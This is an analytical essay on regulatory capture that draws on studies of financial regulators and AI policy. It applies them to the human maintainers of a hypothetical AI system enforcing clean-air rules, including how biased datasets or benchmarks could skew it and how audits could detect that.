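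Kwak draws on studies for all three. People favour members of their own group even when a researcher assigned the groups at random. In one experiment, researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for their answers to a trivia quiz, but chose them almost at random. Other players then offered the stars more money. As for relationships, a study of supermarket cashiers found that a cashier's speed depended on the speed of colleagues who could see her, but only if their shifts overlapped often enough for their opinion of her to matter.

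Kwak uses these mechanisms to help explain how US financial regulators behaved in the two decades before the crisis that began in 2007. In one case, a customer sued Citibank for charging late fees that she said were illegal in California. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main regulator, proposed a rule that defined late fees as interest. The fees then had to comply only with the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had based its card business, and the bank won in the Supreme Court. Other agencies let banks hold less capital against complicated securities, or declined to enforce consumer-protection law against some lenders.

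Regulators' sense of identity favoured the banks because no federal agency had consumer protection as its main task until 2010. People rarely became bank regulators to defend borrowers, so most probably saw themselves as guardians of an efficient financial system. When staff from the new consumer bureau visited a large bank in 2010, an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied. The person worked for the bank's usual regulator, which kept staff permanently on site.

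Finance also had status. At the industry's peak, financial firms hired 40% of the Princeton graduates who went straight into work, and some of the economists who championed efficient markets had won Nobel prizes. The existing capital rules treated all mortgages as half as risky as commercial loans, which was widely known to be wrong. Regulators who could not follow the mathematics of the new risk models had to choose between those rules and a theory with famous supporters.

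Banks had an advantage in building relationships with regulators because they had enough staff to keep attending meetings. In early 2011 Gary Gensler, who chaired the agency that regulates derivatives, estimated that more than 90% of its 475 meetings over the previous five months were with large institutions and corporations.

Kwak does not claim that cultural capture was the main cause of deregulation. Academic theories supported deregulation, and presidents from Ronald Reagan onwards appointed officials who already believed in it. Status and friendship have always influenced people, so they cannot by themselves explain why regulation loosened when it did. Kwak argues that their influence grew as finance became more complicated and better paid. When officials cannot judge an argument on its merits, they rely on how much they trust the person making it.

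### The objection from sincere belief

Many regulators may have sincerely concluded that free financial markets were good for the public. They had respectable reasons to think so, and a mistaken belief is not capture. If culturally captured regulators are always sincere, critics can ask how anyone could tell cultural capture from an honest opinion.

Kwak concedes most of this. He writes in his chapter that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, because there are always several explanations for a person's belief. This kind of influence also works best for ideas that already have good arguments behind them. He again conceded what he called "the identification problem" in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016).

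He replies that a cause can be hard to prove and still be real. Interest groups have a strong incentive to cultivate regulators in this way, and a government that guards only against bribery leaves them free to do it. It might be reasonable to treat such influence as harmless, but he thinks a government should decide this consciously and not by default. He adds that industries will rely more on cultural capture as bribes become riskier.

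In the 2016 post, Kwak also describes a case that he thinks leaves little doubt. The SEC had charged Goldman Sachs over a mortgage investment called Abacus, and James Kidney, an SEC lawyer, wanted to pursue senior executives as well. Leaked emails showed that the head of the team on complex mortgage securities thought of defendants as "good people who have done one bad thing". Kidney had warned colleagues against adopting the thinking of the people they were investigating. Kwak accepts that the SEC might have lost the broader case. The emails are good evidence of sympathy, but Kwak is inferring that it came from a wish to belong to Wall Street's club.

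His reply is a good reason to take precautions, but not to dismiss a particular decision as captured. Sincerity is also the wrong test, because a culturally captured official would be sincere too. The test should be whether she would have reached the same view if a stranger had made the same argument.

Kwak doubts that experiments could settle this for regulatory policy. Maintainers might be easier to study because they deal with many small, similar requests. An agency could send its engineers the same fault report, sometimes under a plant's name and sometimes under a residents' group's, and count how often they acted on each. If the name made a difference, something other than the merits would be influencing the engineers, though the test would not show whether the plants had caused this.

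### Dutch supervisors who say "we"

Veltrop and de Haan (2014), two researchers at the Dutch central bank, tried to measure this kind of identification directly in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*. They surveyed staff at the two bodies that supervise Dutch finance, the central bank and the financial markets authority. About half of Dutch financial supervisors come from the industry, and the 254 in the sample had worked in it for an average of 4.9 years.

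The supervisors rated statements on a seven-point scale. Some statements measured how strongly they identified with the financial sector, such as whether criticism of the sector felt like a personal insult and whether they usually said "we" when talking about it. Others measured how strongly they identified with being a supervisor. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers could not match anyone to a personnel file, so they measured job performance by asking the supervisors to guess how their boss would rate them.

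Supervisors who had worked longer in finance identified more with the industry, although the link was weak (a standardised coefficient of 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match). Those who identified with it more rated their own performance lower (a coefficient of −0.17). Supervisors one standard deviation higher on identification rated themselves about 0.12 points lower on the seven-point scale.

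Among supervisors who identified only weakly with their profession, more years in finance were associated with stronger identification with the sector and, through that, with lower performance. Among those who identified strongly with their profession, this indirect effect was close to zero. Identification with finance did not fade with years spent as a supervisor and was slightly higher among longer-serving staff, which matters for cooling-off periods and staff rotation.

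The evidence on performance is much weaker than that on identification. The raw correlation between identifying with finance and performance was only −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, and the larger negative figure appears only after the analysis controls for how strongly people identified with their profession and their employer. The performance ratings correlated at only 0.17 with the supervisors' formal yearly evaluations. They also covered general matters such as whether someone completes assigned duties, not whether the supervisor was lenient with banks. An unsympathetic boss could see a very industry-friendly supervisor as excellent, or the reverse.

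A single survey also does not establish what causes what. Supervisors who feel they are doing badly might, for example, start to think of themselves as bankers again. The study does show that some supervisors think of the industry they supervise as "we", and that those who used to work in it are more likely to. Whether this changes their decisions remains open.

### Whom maintainers would see as their own kind

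Kwak lists conditions that make cultural capture more likely: regulators who resemble the industry's representatives, an industry with a social purpose or high status, many social ties, and issues so technical that nobody can easily see who benefits. Maintainers could meet most of these conditions. The table contains inferences about how his three mechanisms could apply to the people a maintainer in the clean-air case would deal with.

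| Group | Identity | Status | Relationships |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enforcement staff at the agency | Same employer and mission, different training | Moderate | Daily for agency staff, less so for the contractor's |
| Engineers at the AI supplier | Same training, tools and professional interests | High, with better pay and better-known work | Regular, through updates and support |
| Technical staff at the plants | Same problems with sensors and logs | Mixed | Frequent, through fault reports |
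| Residents near the plants | Little in common at work | Low on technical questions | Rare, mostly complaints |

Veltrop and de Haan's Dutch results concern identification with being a supervisor, a job that exists to keep watch on others, so they don't show that just any strong professional identity would protect maintainers. Maintainers are more likely to be software engineers by profession, like the supplier's staff and some of the plants' staff. Pride in that profession could draw them closer to the people they should keep at a distance. Identifying as enforcement officials would protect them, but engineers who work for a contractor have the least reason to do so.

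Identification with the supplier is probably the strongest outside influence on maintainers. The supplier's engineers build the model that maintainers work with every day, and maintainers who care about AI may admire them much as regulators admired bankers in the 1990s. A maintainer who admires them might trust their assurance that an update is safe and test it less thoroughly. This would mostly help the supplier, although plants could also benefit if the updated model happened to excuse more of their emissions.

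The plants' technical staff have less prestige but a more direct interest in leniency. Suppose the same two engineers, one at the agency and one at a plant, talk every week for three years to work out why a sensor gives faulty readings in cold weather. By then the agency's engineer knows how hard her counterpart tries to keep the boiler within its limit. When he reports that another high reading must be a fault, she may well believe him without checking. She has no such calls with the residents, so nobody she knows will tell her that the reading was right.

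Career history could strengthen this shared outlook. Someone who understands chimney sensors has quite possibly learned about them at a plant, just as many Dutch supervisors learned about finance at a bank. Kwak cites a similar case from Lake Charles, Louisiana. An employee of the federal agency that inspected offshore oil platforms said almost all its inspectors had worked for oil companies on those same platforms, and some were lifelong friends of industry staff. An agency that refused to hire such people would lose much of the knowledge it needs to tell a faulty sensor from a dirty chimney.

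## Control over what maintainers know

Even a maintainer who wants nothing from the plants and has no friends there depends on information that comes mostly from them. Informational capture happens when an outside interest controls decisions by controlling the volume, content or complexity of what officials learn. Legal scholars and economists have described three ways this can happen. An industry can send officials more than they have time to read, be the only source of what they need to know, or make arguments they can't follow and don't want to admit they can't follow.

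### More than anyone can read

In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, the law professor Wagner (2010) traces the problem of volume to reforms meant to open up government. From the 1970s, US law gave the public more access to official records and deliberations and required agencies to take more people's views into account. An agency that writes a rule must now "consider" all the comments it receives, but commenters don't have to sort or shorten what they send. Wagner calls this gap "filter failure".

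A well-funded group can gain in rulemaking by submitting so much material that others struggle to understand it. In most settings, people edit what they say to avoid this. The group can keep sending letters, memoranda, formal comments, petitions and notices of appeal for as long as the rule exists. It doesn't have to convince anyone, because it wins if the other side gives up. Groups with less money can no longer afford to read the record, so they drop out. Officials then lose the people most likely to point out weak claims in the record, just as it grows.

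Suppose the environment agency promises to review every fault report about its AI enforcer. Ten of the thirty maintainers spend a total of 1,200 hours a month on this work. A proper check takes four hours, so they can check 300 reports a month. If each of the 400 plants sends four reports a month, with the raw logs attached, the team receives 1,600 reports and has 45 minutes for each. That is enough time to see whether the form is complete, but not whether the sensor was faulty. A residents' group that sends 12 reports of smoke at night accounts for less than 1% of the total. If the group gets no useful answer for six months, it will probably stop, and then every report the maintainers read will come from a plant.

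This can happen without any of the 400 plants intending it. Wagner thinks information capture can occur even when the dominant parties aren't trying to manipulate anyone and the officials are determined to resist. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, a flood of honest reports would count as drift, not capture.

A legal duty to consider everything is central to Wagner's account, but maintainers may not have that duty. An agency could let them check a random sample of reports and ignore the rest, unless the founding rules give every plant a right to an answer.

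### When only the plants know

More staff would help the maintainers with 1,600 reports. It would help much less if nobody outside the plants knew the answers.

McCarty (2013), in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, a chapter in a book edited by Carpenter and Moss, describes three options US reformers had after the financial crisis that began in 2007. They could restructure the banks, leave them alone, or keep the industry much as it was and strengthen the agencies that oversaw it. The Dodd-Frank reforms mostly took the third approach, which assumes that an agency can acquire the knowledge it needs. That is hard when almost all the experts work for the industry.

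McCarty models such an industry in a later article, *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry*. In the model, a legislature decides whether to give an agency power over a firm. The firm knows what each possible policy would do, but the agency can learn about this only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself.

*A Theory of Soft Capture* also explains how industry can capture regulators by giving them information, without any bribe or threat. It starts from the scarce and inconclusive evidence for cash corruption and the revolving door, although the findings on patent examiners are an important exception. In the clean-air case, relying on the plants' information could suit everyone. A maintainer who accepts the plants' analysis saves weeks of work, her director gets a report on time, and the plants decide what is in it.

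A dataset could mislead maintainers even if everything in it is true. Suppose the AI enforcer issued 2,000 fines last year, and the maintainers want the next version to make fewer mistakes. Only the plants know what was happening inside their boilers. Their trade association reviews the fines and sends the agency 500 that were wrongful, with engineers' notes that prove it.

In all 500 cases, the operator correctly blamed a faulty sensor. But operators blamed the sensor in 1,250 of the 2,000 cases, so they were right only 40% of the time. A model trained only on those 500 will learn that this excuse is always true. The maintainers could correct for this if they had the other 750 cases, but they would again need the plants' help to find out what happened in them.

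Tests can mislead maintainers in the same way. Suppose the association also writes a benchmark, a fixed set of cases that the maintainers use to score each new version. Of its 1,000 cases, 900 involve innocent plants and 100 involve real violations.

| | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Innocent plants that it clears | 85% | 95% |
| Real violations that it catches | 95% | 60% |
| Score on the association's benchmark | 86% | 91.5% |
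| Score on a benchmark with 500 cases of each kind | 90% | 77.5% |

The maintainers would adopt the new version if they used the association's benchmark and reject it if they used the evenly split one. Every case in both benchmarks could be accurate, because the mix of cases decides the result. The right mix isn't obvious, since it depends on how often plants actually break the rules and how bad each kind of mistake is. An engineer at a plant could sincerely think that wrongful fines deserve nine times as much attention as missed violations.

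### Approval as a way to hide ignorance

In the 1990s the banking lobby told regulators, with some justification, that fixed capital requirements had fallen behind the way banks managed risk. Regulators let banks use their own models to calculate the requirements, first for market risk and later for credit risk. Before the 2008 crisis some banks had capital worth as little as 2% of their assets.

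The economist Martin Hellwig thinks regulators were so impressed by the new techniques that they lost sight of the banks' conflict of interest. *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2013) suggests another explanation, that some regulators didn't understand the banks' arguments and approved them to avoid admitting it. This differs from the influence of status that Kwak describes, because a regulator hiding ignorance need not believe the bank.

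Their model has one bank and one regulator, who move in this order:

1. The bank learns whether it is good or bad. A good bank has a 20% chance of getting into distress, and a bad one has an 80% chance. The regulator knows only that half of all banks are good.
2. The bank looks for an argument against stricter regulation. Hakenes and Schnabel picture this as drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs money. Green balls are arguments against regulation and red balls are arguments for it. In a good bank's urn 80% of the balls are green, and in a bad bank's only 20%.
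3. The bank puts back any ball it doesn't like, and shows the regulator one ball or none.
4. The regulator revises their opinion of the bank and decides whether to regulate it.

In the paper's numerical example, regulation costs society 4.4 and the distress of an unregulated bank costs 10. If *φ* is the chance that the bank is good, leaving it alone costs on average

10 · (0.2*φ* + 0.8(1 − *φ*)) = 8 − 6*φ*

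This equals 4.4 when *φ* is 0.6. Without an argument, *φ* is 0.5, so the regulator regulates. To avoid regulation, the bank has to raise the regulator's estimate of *φ* to 0.6.

Every argument a bank would want to show is a green ball, but showing one can still persuade because green balls are harder for a bad bank to find. Balls also differ in complexity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the bank in the example can read those up to 0.7. On average, a good bank needs fewer than two draws to find a green ball it can read, while a bad bank needs about seven, so some bad banks decide that the search isn't worth it.

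Regulation would cost the bank 20 and each draw of an argument costs 1 on average, so about 94% of bad banks would keep drawing until they found an acceptable one. An argument would then raise the regulator's estimate that the bank is good only from 50% to 51.5%. The regulator responds by accepting only arguments with a complexity above 0.432. Complex arguments are no more likely to be true in this model, but the narrower range makes acceptable arguments rarer, which hurts bad banks more. Now 99% of good banks and 66% of bad ones find an argument, and the estimate reaches exactly 60%.

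So far the regulator has understood every argument. Hakenes and Schnabel then suppose that half of all regulators are weaker and understand arguments only up to 0.5. A weaker regulator who admits this accepts arguments between 0.232 and 0.5. That range is exactly as wide as the expert's, so a bad bank has just as much trouble finding an acceptable argument, and in the model the decisions are as good as the expert's.

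Pretending does damage because a weaker regulator who wants to pass for an expert has to accept the same arguments an expert would, including those of complexity 0.5 to 0.7, which the weaker regulator can't understand. A bank can therefore show a red ball of that complexity, which is an argument for regulation, and hope the regulator doesn't recognize it. An expert will see that it supports regulating the bank, but a weaker regulator who is pretending will accept it.

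Bad banks have plenty of red balls, so they use this trick far more often than good banks. With the example's numbers, the formulas imply that experts leave 66% of bad banks unregulated and pretenders leave 95%. A bank that a pretender has approved has a 51% chance of being good, so the pretender has learned almost nothing from the argument.

#### Why the regulator pretends

In the model, a regulator's future salary depends on how expert other people think the regulator is. An expert would either accept an argument or refute it, so a regulator who rejects an argument without refuting it reveals that they didn't understand it. Others then know that the regulator is not an expert.

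Approving a bank exposes a weaker regulator only indirectly, if the bank later gets into trouble, and experts also approve some banks that fail. Hakenes and Schnabel's formulas imply that observers would put the chance that an approving regulator is an expert at 48% if the bank did well and 43% if it did badly. So a weaker regulator who cares enough about reputation does better by approving than by honestly refusing, even when the bank fails. If reputation matters less, only some weaker regulators bluff by approving.

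The result also depends on the gap in skill between the bank and the regulator. If the bank understood no more than the weaker regulator, it could not bluff. If the bank's sophistication rose from 0.7 to 0.94, a regulator who pretended to understand its arguments would understand none of the ones they accepted. Hakenes and Schnabel therefore suggest simpler rules, or higher pay to attract regulators who can keep up with the banks. Failing that, they want a minimum standard that is easy to check, such as a limit on total borrowing that ignores how risky each asset is.

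The paper doesn't test its model against data, and the model probably makes bluffing look easier than it is because it assumes that the regulator sees a single argument and can't ask a colleague for help. A maintainer has 29 colleagues and could get a second opinion without telling the plant.

She might still prefer to approve. Suppose a plant objects to a stricter allowance for sensor error and attaches a 60-page analysis of how gas flows through its chimney, which only the plants' own engineers can assess. The maintainer's training is in software, so she should be able to say without much embarrassment that she doesn't understand chimneys. Admitting confusion would be more embarrassing if the plants hired AI specialists and the 60 pages were about the model she maintains. By this theory, a maintainer is most tempted to approve something she doesn't understand when it concerns the field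 in which she is supposed to be the expert, and the AI supplier's engineers know that field at least as well as she does.

### What studies of AI policy have found

Researchers have begun to study how companies influence the legislators, officials and advisers who shape government rules for AI. None of the three studies below covers maintainers of AI enforcers, so they show which methods AI companies already use but not whether those methods would work on maintainers.

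For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts, mostly in the United States, in early 2024. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. The researchers showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
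| --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting (steering which problems and solutions officials discuss) | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Academic capture (shaping research through funding, jobs or computing power) | 10 |
| Information management (withholding information or releasing it selectively) | 9 |
| Status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Information overload | 1 |

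Most of the methods near the top influence what officials know and think about, and several resemble the clean-air examples. One researcher complained that companies treat the diversity of people in AI-generated images as the main measure of whether a system is ethical, which leaves out most of the harm. This is the same kind of influence as writing the benchmark. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know more than their critics and can produce more figures.

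Wagner's mechanism, by contrast, came up once, when an interviewee mentioned the many industry comments on a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. That is weak evidence that flooding is rare, because the United States was not enforcing any rules for general-purpose AI at the time, so companies had few rulemakings to flood. The counts also show how many interviewees thought a channel was important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured.

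In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues are much more alarmed, and want policymakers and the public to treat capture as an emergency. They sorted the methods AI companies use into 27 mechanisms in five categories, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Attempts to shape public debate and knowledge were among the most common, along with evading or misreading the law. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 of the articles.

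The list of mechanisms is useful, and includes some that could reach a maintainer without anyone contacting her, such as paying for research or letting industry groups set technical standards. The counts are less useful, partly because they vary with the source of the articles. The researchers picked 25 articles from a collection that they and their colleagues had gathered, and lobbying appeared in 40% of those but in only 3% of the 75 they drew from Reuters. Two people read each article, and they initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100, though they later resolved their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues say they don't try to measure how much capture occurs. They also count breaking existing law as a mechanism, which by Carpenter and Moss's definition would not be capture unless it diverted the rules or their enforcement.

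In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing informational capture directly. They collected 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information that US federal agencies had issued about AI, and used a language model to extract the evidence each comment cited. If companies used comments to overwhelm agencies with technical material, their comments should contain the most of it.

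Comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

They had also wrongly expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did. Of the 779 commenters in that part of the analysis, 38 made 55% of the self-citations, and those 38 included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities. Tran and colleagues therefore think the risk lies with particular organisations that keep introducing their own evidence.

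This is good evidence against one version of Wagner's theory, but the design leaves another version largely untested. Comparing comments of equal length removes differences in length, which are part of flooding. The researchers also left out extra attachments, where a party might put most of its material, and the study could not cover phone calls and meetings. They also don't know what effect any citation had.

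Other research suggests that even comments that get an agency's attention often change little. Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text. Agencies may acknowledge comments mainly to protect themselves in court.

### When relying on the plants becomes capture

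Much of what the plants tell the maintainers is true, such as a report that a sensor reads high in freezing weather, and enforcement would be worse without this information. Reiss objects that calling a close relationship "capture" condemns it before anyone has examined its benefits. Wei and colleagues also think some industry participation is desirable, especially where it gives regulators expertise or a better view of what companies are doing.

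Tai's *Regulatory Capture and Quality* gives a less obvious reason to tolerate some influence. In its model, an industry spends money to shift an official's preferences, and some of that spending also produces information that leads to better regulation. The industry can have more reason to produce this information if it might win the official over, so it may be a mistake to make officials completely immune to capture. The plants might pay $2 million for a study of sensor errors in cold weather if they thought it could change the allowance, and nothing if they knew it couldn't. Whether the study is worth the risk depends on how much the maintainers learn from it and how far it biases them.

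Reliance on the plants is therefore capture only if they mean to divert enforcement through it. The association's dataset of 500 wrongful fines could fall on either side of that line:

- If the association says that it picked out only the errors, and the maintainers combine them with a random sample of other fines, enforcement becomes more accurate.
- If it presents the 500 as typical, knowing that operators were wrong in 750 other cases, and the next version excuses real releases, that is capture. Every record is still true, and the maintainers don't know that anything is wrong.

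The same question of intent applies to the 60-page analysis. In Hakenes and Schnabel's model, a bank that bluffs can see that its ball is red, but a plant's engineers may believe an analysis that is wrong. An outsider would find it very hard to tell whether they were bluffing.

People also expect a party to a dispute to present its own side. Lawyers routinely select evidence, which does little harm when someone competent argues the other side. In the comments Tran and colleagues studied, universities and civil society groups brought more evidence than businesses did. The maintainers' fault reports lack this balance because the residents downwind don't have the boiler logs.

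## Whether technical opacity makes capture easier

The residents downwind can't see inside the boilers, and they can't see inside the AI enforcer either. Opacity is the difficulty, for anyone outside the technical team, of seeing what a change to the system does and why someone made it. It seems likely to help an outside interest capture the maintainers, and the argument for this has four premises:

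1. Few people can read a change to the system and tell what it does.
2. Those who can are a small group who look to the same employers for their next job.
3. One change affects every case at once.
4. A favour can pass as a technical fix.

If all four premises are true, an interest that targets maintainers has few people to win over, gets a lot in return and runs little risk of discovery. But a premise helps show that maintainers are easier to capture than officials only if it is less true of officials, and nobody can see why an official closed a case either.

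No one appears to have tested the argument on the maintainers of an AI enforcer. The closest evidence comes from bank regulation, where banks' own risk models replaced fixed rules, and from two technology companies where insiders altered an automated system.

### Who can read a change

Some changes are opaque only if the agency keeps them secret. A resident who compared the two versions would understand that the allowance for sensor error had risen from 5% to 12%, or that an instruction to give operators the benefit of the doubt had been added.

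Retraining is harder to read because it changes a vast number of neural weights at once, and nobody, including the engineer who did it, can tell from the new weights how the system will treat a particular plant. If she relabels a batch of emission spikes as equipment failures, she has to test the new version to learn how many more spikes it excuses. It might excuse fewer than the plants hoped, or mostly help plants that offered her nothing. An official who cancels a fine, by contrast, knows exactly what the plant has gained. The changes that outsiders find hardest to read are therefore also less reliable as favours.

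People can also notice a change without reading it, because technical opacity hides how a change works better than it hides what the change does. For example, a journalist who knows nothing about neural networks can still count the fines an enforcer issues.

### Who employs the few

Without career data on maintainers, the premise about shared employers relies on analogy. The best reason to take it seriously is that some patent examiners favoured the law firms that later hired them.

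A small group is not always easier to capture, because an agency can watch thirty maintainers more closely than several hundred inspectors. The group's possible employers, such as the plants and the AI supplier, also have different interests.

Technical opacity probably matters most for the people who check the maintainers' work. Anyone skilled enough to test an AI enforcer is likely to come from the same labour market as its maintainers and may hope for a job at the same companies. That hope could make them as reluctant as the maintainers to offend those companies.

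### What a uniform favour leaves behind

Maintainers are more valuable targets for capture because they can change enforcement for all 400 plants at once, as the bribery calculation showed. But a favour given equally to every plant is also easier to see in the figures.

Suppose the AI enforcer issues 2,000 fines a year, or about 154 every four weeks, and the larger allowance would prevent 30% of them. It would then issue about 108 in the four weeks after the update. If violations are independent of each other, chance typically moves a count of 154 up or down by about 12, so a fall of 46 is far too large to be luck. Now suppose a human inspector overlooks two of the five violations committed in a year at the plant she inspects. The count falls from five to three, but chance alone typically moves it by about two, so the fall could easily be luck.

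Scattered favours can be detected. Tabakovic and Wollmann found them among patent examiners, but they needed just over a million applications to do it.

A careful maintainer could raise the allowance by half a point a month for 14 months. Each step would prevent about four of the roughly 167 fines a month, which nobody would notice. Fines can also fall for innocent reasons, such as cleaner plants or a mild winter, so the figures can show that something changed but not why.

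### Favours that look like repairs

A favour can pass as a fix, as the clean-air example showed, but officials can disguise favours too. An inspector who closes a case as a favour can say that the operator's explanation convinced her.

A maintainer's technical claim can be easier to check later than an inspector's impression of an operator. If a maintainer says that the sensors read 7% high in freezing weather, another engineer can test this by putting a reference sensor next to one of them, but nobody can go back to the conversation in which the inspector found the operator convincing. A long, difficult justification is harder to check, and a reviewer who can't follow it may approve it to avoid looking ignorant, as in Hakenes and Schnabel's model.

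Decisions not to act are the easiest to disguise. A maintainer who leaves a bug unfixed can say that the team was short of time, which is often true.

### Running the same case twice

The main argument against the four premises is that an agency can do things with software that it can't do with a person, such as having an AI enforcer decide the same case a thousand times with no memory of its earlier decisions.

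| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rerun a case with only the plant's name changed | Leniency that depends on who the plant is | Leniency that depends on something else the plant has, such as an old boiler |
| Run last year's cases through the old and new versions | Everything that an update changed in those decisions | A bias that was there from the start |
| Compare the number of fines before and after an update | A large favour to all the plants | A favour that grows in small steps |

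With software, a tester could rerun a case that a plant won, putting a rival's name in place of the plant's, and see whether the rival would have lost. A similar test for people sends engineers the same fault report under different names. It can reveal a general bias but can't recreate a particular decision.

These advantages exist only if the agency keeps a complete copy of every version, including the weights, instructions, thresholds and exemption list. It also has to keep the logs and the sensor readings as the system received them. If the enforcer runs on a commercial model, the supplier has to keep the old model available.

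Somebody outside the team also needs to be able to run these versions, since the maintainers' summary would show only what they chose to include. That person needs the skill to design fair comparisons and should have no stake in the result. The same model can respond differently to identical input, so the tester has to run each case several times before treating a difference as real.

If the agency meets none of these conditions, it has the opacity of software without the benefits. Even if it meets all of them, ordinary testing can miss some of an AI model's behaviour.

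### When banks' own models replaced fixed rules

German banks provide an unusually clean test of what happens when one thing changes and everything else stays the same. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, to absorb losses. Under the Basel I agreement of 1988, regulators sorted loans into broad groups, each with a fixed weight that determined how much capital a bank needed.

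Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks either keep fixed risk weights or use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default within a year. The higher the estimate, the more capital the bank needed. Supervisors had to approve each model, and the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tracks the results of the new model-based approach to 2012, using the German central bank's register of large loans. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample adopted the approach, but they were mostly the largest banks and made about half of the loans.

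Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years each of these banks had some loans under the new approach and others under the old one. The banks reported an estimated chance of default for both, but the estimate affected their capital only under the new approach. Sometimes two banks lent to the same company in the same year, and only one stood to gain from a low estimate.

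The banks that stood to gain typically put the same company's chance of default 22–29% lower than other banks did, for example at 0.71–0.78% instead of 1%. Behn and colleagues calculate that this reduced the capital required for a typical loan by 12.5–17.5%. Across all loans under the new approach, required capital would have been €34.7 billion (76%) higher if it had reflected how many borrowers defaulted.

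Honest mistakes could produce low estimates too, but three findings suggest that incentives were at work:

- **Interest rates.** Banks charged more for the loans they reported as safer. An earlier draft, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), gives average rates of 8.9% under the new approach and 7.7% under the old one, though only for the small share of loans where they could work out the rate.
- **Rewards.** The understatement was greatest where it saved the most capital. The formula rewards a low estimate most for safe borrowers. According to the draft, cutting half a percentage point from an estimate of 1% lowers the loan's weight by about 30 points, while the same cut from 3% lowers it by only 8. Banks that were short of capital also reported lower estimates for the same company.
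- **Discretion.** The results were worse under an advanced version of the approach, which also let banks estimate how much they would lose if a borrower defaulted.

Behn and colleagues also considered innocent explanations. Supervisors discouraged banks from overriding approved models too often, so rigid rules might have made the estimates worse, but then the banks with more discretion should have done better. Banks might also have exaggerated the risk in models still awaiting approval, to look cautious, but in the draft those estimates matched actual defaults on average.

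The most worrying finding for maintainers is that nobody seems to have edited anything. Estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when the loans moved to the new approach. The gap came mainly from new lending. In 2010 the models understated defaults on loans from the year after the reform by about one percentage point more than on loans from the year before it. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops working once people have a reason to influence it, and say their paper is not about outright fraud. Comparing old and new versions of a model might have revealed nothing, because the bias came in with the new borrowers.

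Similarly, *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Houben, 2018) summarises a study that found banks under-report risk when their capital is low, which is when regulators most need accurate figures.

### How far a bank's model resembles an AI enforcer

Bank risk models have a lot in common with AI enforcers. Many banks run more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters, and technical staff have to keep recalibrating them. A public authority approves the models but knows less about them than the people who built them.

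A bank's modellers work for the bank, while maintainers employed by the agency have much less reason to help the plants. The equivalent in the clean-air case would be for each plant to calibrate its own sensors and the agency to approve the result. The German evidence therefore shows how much bias can get past an approving authority when the modellers have a motive, but it is weak evidence of how often maintainers would have one. It is most relevant where the agency relies on the plants' own data, as with the trade association's set of 500 wrongful fines.

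Bias in an AI enforcer could also be harder to find. Behn and colleagues could check default estimates against what happened, because a borrower either defaults within the year or doesn't. But when a sensor misses a release of smoke, there may be no record of it.

Still, the study supports the idea that models leave a trace. Behn and colleagues found the bias by comparing banks with each other, using data the central bank had already collected. Supervisors had examined each model and banks had to validate their models every year, yet the understatement appeared every year until the data ended. The results were weaker for the 0.1% of firms that had an outside credit rating. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks were more careful with these firms because the supervisor could compare their estimates with the ratings.

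### The case for simple rules

If complicated models are easy to manipulate, regulators could use simpler ones. *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), by Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England, makes the best-known argument for doing so. They point out that a dog catches a frisbee without solving Newton's equations, by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant. They think bank regulators should also rely on a few robust rules of thumb.

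Basel I was 30 pages long, and a bank could work out its capital with a pad and pen. Basel II had 347 pages and Basel III had 616. A large bank's capital calculation might now depend on several million parameters, which the bank usually estimates from short runs of data. Haldane and Madouros argue that this makes banks' figures nearly impossible to compare and gives banks "near-limitless scope for arbitrage".

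One study tested simple and complex measures on about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. In the financial crisis, 37 of them failed or needed government intervention. The official capital ratio, which weights assets by risk, did not differ significantly between the banks that failed and those that survived. The leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets regardless of risk, was on average 1.2 percentage points lower at the banks that failed, a statistically significant difference.

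Haldane and Madouros found the reverse among some 8,500 mostly small American banks, where the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. They suggest that an existing leverage limit may have pushed American banks towards riskier assets, or that complex rules may work better where risks are easier to estimate. In a later article, Aikman and colleagues again found that simple indicators were often better at predicting which large banks failed in the crisis.

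These tests measure how well a rule predicts failure, but one that predicts well can still be easy to bend. According to Kwak (2012), supporters of simple rules claim that they are easier to monitor and harder to game, which is the link to capture. Their opponents answer that a complicated world needs complicated rules.

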